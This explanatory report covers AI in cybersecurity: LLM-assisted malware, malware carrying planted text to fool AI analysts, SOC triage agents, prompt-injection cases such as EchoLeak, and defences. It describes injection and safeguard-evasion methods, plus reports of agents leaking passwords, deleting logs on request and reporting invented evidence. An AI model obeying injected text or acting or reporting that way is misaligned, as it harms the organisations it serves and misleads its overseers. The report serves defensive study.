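Later work has not overturned the finding but has added little new evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases and noted that some were demonstrations by academics without malice. The Gmail test was also a demonstration of this kind. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence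 of intruders doing so, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than reporting a new search. Gradient evasion has worked in tests, including one against a live service, but no criminal use of it has been well documented.

### Malware that language models rewrite or pad

Language models make evasion easier for attackers because they can rewrite code without any knowledge of the detector. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had begun using AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. By 11 May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed four malware families in which a language model helped to disguise the code. It described such work as "often experimental", and the four families had reached quite different stages of development.

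The malware samples PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE both request code from Google's Gemini while running. Fresh code can defeat signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini to update itself. HONESTCUE requested code for its second stage, which fetches and starts further malware, and ran that code in memory so that it left no file on the disk to scan. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group with limited technical skill, and called PROMPTFLUX's use of Gemini experimentation. Although malware developers made both samples, the evidence is about as strong as a test showing that the method can run.

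Relying on an outside model is also a weakness for attackers, because the provider can close their account. But the account may be hard to spot. Google notes that HONESTCUE's request would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know its source.

Intruders linked to Russia have used AI-written padding in real attacks on Ukrainian organisations. The malware they used, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contains large amounts of harmless code that does nothing useful for the attacker. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Comments in CANFAIL's code point out which blocks the program never uses, and Google infers from them that the attackers had asked a model for filler.

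Such filler easily meets one of Pierazzi's constraints, because inactive code doesn't stop the malware from working. It does badly on two others, because a tool that removes unused code might strip out much of it, and a human analyst would soon find the daylight saving checks suspicious. It may still work against a detector used without such a tool or an analyst. Google describes the filler's probable purpose but gives no figures on whether it helped either malware family avoid detection.

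### Malware that addresses AI analysts

A language model that examines a suspicious file also reads any text the attacker has put in it. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. AI office assistants have the same weakness, but attackers who use prompt injection in malware usually want to get a verdict of "harmless" or stop the analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for any attempt to obstruct automated AI analysis, whatever the method.

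The first publicly documented example was an unfinished program called Skynet, uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a crude instruction telling AI models to report that it was not malware. Check Point Research tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The security company Koi found a similar message in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package stole passwords and keys from developers' computers and had almost 17,000 downloads. Those downloads don't show that the message worked, because the package had been malicious since an earlier version and Koi did not know whether the message had fooled any tool.

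Later attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware that it links with high confidence to North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about errors such as running out of memory, apparently to convince an AI analyst that its session is failing. A month after the file was uploaded to VirusTotal, the antivirus products there that inspect files without running them still did not flag it. The messages were aimed at language models rather than these conventional scanners, so the missed detections are not evidence that the messages worked.

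Some attackers try to turn a model's safeguards against the defender. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks a provider uses to block harmful use, and they may lead a model to refuse to analyse a file that mentions nuclear or biological weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of spyware with such text at the start of its code. The computer skips the text when it runs the program, and conventional detection still works. SentinelLABS also mentions a misleading header in the Hades malware, which spread through PyPI, a public library of Python code. According to SC Media, the security firm Socket initially found 37 malicious Hades files across 19 PyPI packages.

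At the end of August 2026, Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported the same idea in an attack script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group had put a fake request about building a nuclear weapon in a comment. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) named the technique. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports do not identify any model or product that the technique got past. Attempts to mislead AI analysts have appeared in real attacks, but the evidence that they can succeed comes from tests.

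In one of those tests, reported in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), false text changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict from malicious to harmless on 30 of 35 files, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly lowered the severity or confidence of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an old model by then, but an analyst who works through alerts in order of severity could also miss a file that a newer model rated as less severe.

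Telling the model to be more careful helps only partly. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to verify what it read, it still cleared 42.9% of the malicious files. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) also tested controls outside the model. Two models each analysed 20 programs containing planted text, and in 35 of the 40 cases they proposed an unsafe action the text was meant to trigger. Presenting the programs' contents strictly as data reduced this to 15 cases. A separate check on which actions the analyst had authorised then blocked all 15 unsafe actions and allowed all 40 legitimate requests in the comparison.

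The same study found that an attacker can mislead a system that combines several analysis tools by planting a false claim in a program. Each tool may report the claim, and a system that counts reports will treat them as independent confirmation. With three widely used tools, such a system accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When Santos-Grueiro grouped reports that came from the same source, the system accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The programs were made for the experiment, so these figures do not show how often real malware would succeed.

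Refusals are simpler to remedy, because they let malware through only if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a sign that the file is safe. BugsToday recommends running further checks on any file that a model refuses to examine. The nuclear weapons text would then be more likely to draw attention to the malware than to hide it.

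## Language models in the work of security teams

Detectors produce alerts, and someone has to find out which ones matter. Larger organisations leave this to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the network and investigates suspicious activity, while smaller firms often pay another company to do it. Teams usually receive more alerts than they can read. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for this work. The survey found that teams never investigate 55% of their alerts and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one.

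Analysts first used language models mainly to look things up and to write. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned commands and 22% concerned writing or editing text. Newer tools are agents that investigate alerts themselves.

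### One alert from arrival to response

Suppose Harrow Valves pays such a team, and an alert arrives because the accounts clerk's login has connected to the engineering server at two in the morning.

The analyst first needs context, such as which machine the login came from, who owns it and what else it did that night. This information is spread across different systems, and each lookup depends on the one before. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes an agent built for this job over 14 months in a large university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The agent searches the logs, checks the reputation of outside addresses, traces an internal address to a device and its owner, and drafts a report. It has read-only access, so a failed run wastes time but changes nothing. The dangerous mistake at this stage is to search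 the wrong hour or the wrong machine, find nothing, and take that as evidence that the login was harmless.

Next, the model turns the logs into a summary that an analyst can read in a minute. It may leave out the line that matters, or invent one. In one university case, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. In another case, the alert linked to known malware as background information, and the agent reported that malware as if it had been found on the computer.

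Judging an alert's severity takes local knowledge that may not be in the logs. The university's agent labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary where students run their own devices. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager reports that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Harrow's model would need information about whether the clerk was finishing the year-end accounts. If it wrongly attributed the alert to that work, the team might close the alert and leave the intruders free to reach the payroll and the backups.

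The model then proposes a response, such as disabling the clerk's account or disconnecting the server. A bad proposal does little harm if somebody reads it before it is carried out. The university's analysts deleted the proposed action in 34 of 108 cases and never added a stronger one.

Some responses do more harm than others when carried out by mistake. One analyst in the study by Thurner and colleagues argued that delay is riskier than locking the wrong account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The SOC manager pointed out that isolating a critical server by mistake disrupts the business. Harrow might lose a night's production, and hospital staff could lose access to their patients' records during treatment.

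### Trials of speed and accuracy

Microsoft has run most of the controlled trials, which test its own product, Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these. Outside participants did four tasks: summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing an incident report and following a guided response. A random half had Copilot. Microsoft reports that in the trial with 147 experienced professionals, those with Copilot put 49% more facts into their summaries and were 12% more accurate at analysing scripts. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* puts the professionals' overall gains at 22% in speed and 7% in accuracy. Novices gained more in accuracy, 35% according to Microsoft.

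*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Their tasks involved sign-in problems and device management, so the results are only indirect evidence of how Copilot affects the handling of attacks.

The field study *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' resolution times were 30% shorter relative to the comparison group, a result that only just reached significance (p = 0.049). There was no significant difference in the first two months. Because the organisations chose whether to buy Copilot, the difference may have other causes. As the researchers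 acknowledge, a team with a newly enlarged budget might have bought Copilot and hired more analysts at the same time.

Closing incidents faster is an improvement only if the verdicts are right. Microsoft also says in its marketing that Copilot reduced the probability of an incident being reopened by 68%, but the reopening rate doesn't include wrongly closed incidents if nobody notices the mistake.

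*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a later trial that measured accuracy directly. Each of 167 analysts judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. A third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

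Analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that analysts read only the emails the agent flags as malicious, while the agent closes the rest. They also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the original collection. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious mail, the 6.5-fold increase in speed falls to 3.1-fold. More than four fifths of the gain came from shortening the queue, and the rest from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and reasons.

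Microsoft (2026) later cited "independent randomized controlled studies" in which the same agent made verdicts 77% more accurate. The same figure appears in the trial by Bono, who works for Microsoft. The company also reports that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, more than 200 hours a month.

The university study is independent of any vendor, although the researchers were evaluating an agent they had built. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The two busiest analysts took a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes per alert, having earlier estimated 10 to 20 and about 15 minutes by hand. A third analyst took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and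 colleagues put the time saved at 30–50%, but this figure rests largely on the analysts' own accounts, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent.

### Tests of agents that investigate alone

Results are weaker when no analyst corrects the agent. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. All five ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and could search the network's logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to a person. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

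Empty searches partly explain why the agents dismissed real attacks. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one returned records. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although a wrong dismissal may permanently end the investigation. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 correct ones.

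Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the share that came from the attack.

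The test was narrow, however, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have beaten every agent by escalating only the alerts from those two rules. Attacks also made up an unrealistically large share of the alerts. The new system wrongly escalated about 1% of harmless alerts, so if only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, roughly 8% of its escalations would be correct.

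Investigating a whole incident is harder than sorting alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 229 questions about 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident. But it answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in 5. The two models each fully solved one of the six malware-analysis cases, and each answered about 42% of the questions on the hardest case. GPT-5 also refused some of the work, so the researchers had to get around its safeguards to complete the test. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better.

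### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A better model's remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to notice. In tests by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-4o left 25.8% of questions unanswered and answered 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 left only 0.4% unanswered but still answered 14.9% wrongly. An analyst using GPT-5 would see fewer errors, but would also get fewer warnings that a question was beyond the model's ability.

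Bono's trial has the best evidence on how analysts respond to such errors. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some, including malicious emails falsely labelled "safe" with a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for the group without AI. The two groups did not differ significantly on harmless emails falsely labelled "malicious". The analysts seem to have checked "malicious" verdicts more carefully than "safe" ones.

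The analysts caught more than half of the malicious emails that the agent had called safe. Bono nevertheless concludes that people gain little by reading emails the agent has cleared, so the agent may as well close them automatically. If it had done so, the analysts would never have seen the malicious ones. Whether catching them justifies the reading time depends on how often the agent misses an attack and how much harm a missed attack does.

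The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside security in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Tired security analysts with a long queue also have good reason to avoid extra effort. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's answers.

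Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The university's analysts barely used their agent until it began attaching screenshots of the sources it had consulted, which they could check at a glance. Within three months they were using it for up to 65% of a week's alerts. Analysts can confirm from a screenshot that a search result is real, but they can't tell from it whether the agent failed to run a search it should have.

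There is much less evidence that junior analysts lose skills or never acquire them. Thurner and colleagues report one analyst's forecast that the SOC could raise a generation unable to work without language models, which the analyst compared to forgetting how to read a paper map. *Trusting the Tool* mentions a study of office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. At the university, one analyst said after a few months, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which shows dependence but not necessarily a loss of ability.

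Some of Thurner's interviewees noticed that junior staff seem to benefit most from a model's help, but that it may take an expert to spot its mistakes. For this reason, the researchers at the university gave the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. Yet newcomers learn partly by working through routine alerts, the ones an agent can most easily take over. Models can also help train newcomers, and one security chief said that a training assistant had made this much faster.

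### How much teams let the model do

Teams can give a model three degrees of authority. A model that assists gathers evidence and writes, while a person decides and acts. A model that acts with approval prepares a step, such as locking the clerk's account, and waits for someone to confirm it. A model that acts without approval locks the account and reports afterwards. Closing an alert is also an action. Microsoft's phishing agent closes emails without review if it classifies them as harmless, so it acts without approval on most of the mail it handles.

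The main reason to let an agent act without approval is speed. If one group of intruders can hand access to a network to another in 22 seconds, an approval that takes ten minutes may come too late. An approver who confirms everything out of habit also adds delay but little protection. But an agent that can disable accounts is itself a useful target for attackers, and its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them. A team might therefore let the agent lock a single account but require approval to isolate a server.

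Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred to have models assist them, and only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. One exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, which had automated parts of its incident response. The company used a model to assess "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

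Surveys give a rough idea of how common agents are. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 25% of the security teams surveyed by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint were using agents, 20% were running a pilot and 20% had no plans to try them. In the Dropzone survey, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Neither figure measures how many teams let AI act without human approval. An autonomous investigation may end with a recommendation to a person, and the teams using agents in the Flashpoint survey include some whose agents only look up information or rank alerts and others whose agents block internet addresses.

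## AI tools as a new way into an organisation

An agent that can lock accounts would be as useful to an intruder as to the security team that runs it, and many other departments now have agents too. Suppose Harrow Valves gives its accounts clerk an assistant that reads email, searches the company's files and pays invoices. The assistant has logins to internal systems and can act on text written by strangers. An intruder who wants the payroll may then only have to get the assistant to read a piece of text, and not need the clerk's password or a flaw in the gateway.

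This kind of access can do harm even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the settings stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

### Why models obey text they should only read

Prompt injection works because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document into a single prompt, and the language model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the website's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that it never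 treats the text as a command, but current language models have no such separation between instructions and other text.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the CV for interview. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system, but the model may still follow the instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

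The damage depends on what the model can do. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker with few rights can get a more privileged system to act for them. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow. That may mean one wasted interview for the recruiter, but it would mean a series of payments to a criminal's account for Harrow.

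Filters can catch some injected text, but attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some. Filters also raise false alarms. When Google searched public web pages for typical injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Developers can also mark outside text as data, or train a model to prioritise its developer's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the model must still distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore.

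### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak that material. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed no login and the recipient did not have to click anything. The email got past a Microsoft classifier designed to detect prompt injection, and the attack then bypassed a safeguard that removed links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning the material available to the assistant when it answers.

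Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Usually, the injected text makes the assistant put private data into the address of a link, which sends the data to the attacker when the user clicks it. Willison calls the three conditions for such a theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the injected text.

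Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product was exposed, but not that anyone lost data.

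### How often injection succeeds in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models as they used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was misled at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker could reuse them against different products.

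Some newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a benchmark in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the figures rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, and the rate could be higher in practice because real attackers choose whatever works best.

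Even a low success rate may be too high, because a message costs almost nothing to send. If the 0.2% rate held outside the benchmark, an attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 assistants would succeed against about 20 of them.

The results also depend heavily on the test. In the benchmark that Schneier quotes, GPT-5.6 Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and attackers succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna was the strongest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of 2.94% against Luna and 3.77% against Sol in those tests. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, so a good score on direct attacks is weak evidence of how safely a model reads email. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security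 vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Experts disagree about whether prompt injection can be completely prevented. Schneier writes that this is impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about users persuading a model to break its own rules, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. David C says only that there may never be a complete fix, which seems easier to defend. Neither view is very reassuring for a company that has to use today's models. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts, but still advises against using a model where a successful one could cause irreversible damage.

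### What attackers have tried

Google searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. It then used Gemini to judge the intent of the matching text and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners.

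Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not give the number of pages. The archive leaves out most social media, and it cannot show attacks like EchoLeak, which would have arrived by email. The search counted attempts, so it does not show whether any assistant followed the injected instructions.

Interest has grown since then. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents.

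### Tampered components

Criminals have had clearer success against the software that surrounds AI models. An organisation that uses a model usually installs free libraries, connectors and add-ons. In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these components, and the victims install it themselves.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one such campaign. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The projects included Trivy, a tool that scans for vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, which connects a company's software to models from different providers. The group got in through tampered packages on PyPI and malicious changes it proposed to the projects' code. It then planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems victims used to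 build their software. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

Mandiant responded to numerous incidents connected with the campaign, so it did cause harm, but Google does not give the number of victims or the cost. The same method works on any popular package, so AI did not make the attack possible. LiteLLM was an especially useful target because a company may keep its keys for several AI providers there. Google also warns that intruders could use a victim's own models to find and steal sensitive data, but does not report that TeamPCP did this.

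Add-ons for agents carry a similar risk. OpenClaw is an agent with extensive access to its user's computer, and people can extend it with packages called skills. In February 2026, VirusTotal researchers reported malicious packages that posed as skills and contained hidden routines for running unauthorised code. VirusTotal now scans every skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace, which then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. The scan uses a language model, so an attacker may try to mislead it with planted text, as some malware authors have tried with AI analysts.

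### Stolen access to models

The best models cost money to use, and providers ban customers they catch misusing them, so attackers look for access that is cheap and hard to trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group linked to China try to use a program that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts. Another pooled accounts from several providers behind a relay. Pooling can also hide misuse, because a provider that sees only part of a group's activity may not recognise it as an attack.

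Free-trial abuse mainly costs the AI companies, but other organisations pay when someone steals their keys. In *LLMjacking* (2024), the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud logins to reach hosted AI models. It estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if the intruders used the models as much as the account allowed. The cloud keys that TeamPCP stole could also give access to hosted models or rented computing power, but Google does not report that the group used them for either purpose.

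### Insecure code from AI assistants

An AI coding assistant can also create vulnerabilities by mistake. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a common security flaw was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Because they deliberately chose scenarios prone to flaws, the figure does not measure what share of ordinary AI-written code is insecure.

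Two studies compared the security of code that people wrote with and without an AI assistant. Perry and colleagues gave programming tasks to 47 people in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Those with an assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C* (2022), in which 58 students wrote a shopping-list program. Those with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. The two studies used different tasks and programming languages, and neither was large.

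All three studies used models that are now several years old. Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Its tasks also invited known types of flaw. Models have improved considerably since then, so even this figure may be out of date. These studies counted flaws in code written for a test, so they don't show how often attackers have broken in through AI-written code.

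### Countermeasures and their costs

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and considering whether a simpler process would work. That would rule out Harrow's assistant and many of the uses companies buy agents for.

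A company that goes ahead anyway should start with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agencies describe an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's rights, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Narrower rights and logins that expire after each task would limit the damage. David C recommends that a model have no more rights than the person whose text it is processing. Harrow's assistant would then lose access to the payroll whenever it read a stranger's email. The drawbacks are that the clerk could no longer ask it to check such an email against confidential files, and that someone has to keep the permissions up to date.

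Assigning reading and acting to separate agents, as the agencies suggest, can preserve more of the benefit. At Harrow, a model without tools could read each invoice and pass only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number to a separate payment program. A hidden instruction to search the payroll would fail, because the model could not search and the program would not accept instructions. A false account number could still get through, so the program would also have to check it against the supplier's record. This arrangement takes more work to build, and it suits invoices better than emails that might ask for anything.

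Human approval is most useful for actions that are damaging or hard to undo, such as sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Requiring a person to review every log deletion before it happens would prevent this. However, approval takes staff time, and the approver needs to see the actual payment or command because a model that has been misled may describe it inaccurately.

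A company can take similar care with components by installing only tools and versions it has checked. This protects against tampered updates but can delay genuine patches, leaving the company exposed for longer.

Logging helps a company notice an attack and work out what happened. David C suggests recording tool use and possibly everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning. But the agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret, and that an intruder who acts through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. Full logs also contain any confidential material the agent has read, so the company has to protect them. The agencies advise against letting agents write to their own logs. In later advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentions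 live monitoring and a way to interrupt or stop an agent, though stopping an agent only helps if someone notices the problem before the agent has finished.

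## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

AI coding assistants can add security flaws to a program, but language models can also find existing ones. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in much the same way.

### How models search for flaws

Before language models, automated testing relied heavily on fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and records the ones that make it crash, because a crash can mean that an attacker could corrupt the program's memory. Fuzzers have found many flaws, but they are little use for finding flaws that never cause a crash. Other tools scan code for known dangerous patterns without running it, but miss flaws that don't match any of the patterns.

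A language model can also infer what a developer meant the code to do and identify where it does something else. Suppose the software on Harrow's gateway requires a second proof of identity at every login, except for one kind of request that its developer assumed would always come from a trusted machine. Nothing crashes and no line looks dangerous, but anyone who can imitate that request can skip the check. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that leading models are getting better at finding such contradictions, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems.

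Models can look for flaws by both reading a program's code and running it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a model that it announced on 7 April 2026 and at first shared only with selected partners and open-source developers. An agent reads a project's code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. Another agent then reviews the report and filters out trivial problems. If the flaw corrupts memory, a standard checking tool can confirm it, which makes invented reports easy to catch. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. A flaw like the one in Harrow's gateway is harder to confirm because someone must first decide whether the developer intended the exception.

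Models also find crash-causing bugs that fuzzers miss. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that 16 years of fuzzing and human review had missed because only a very unusual video file would trigger it. Anthropic did not consider the bug critical and thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

### DARPA's competition and Google's tools

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25% respectively.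 DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so some accounts still give lower percentages for the final.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. None was for the six real flaws in programs written in C, a language in which memory errors are common.

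DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task. In the slides, a task is a single success, such as proving that a flaw exists or supplying a patch, so $152 is not the cost of both finding and fixing a flaw. Together, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That average is so high partly because seven teams were searching the same code. Neither average includes the two years spent building the systems.

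After the final, DARPA offered the finalists bonuses for using their systems on important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended in March 2026.

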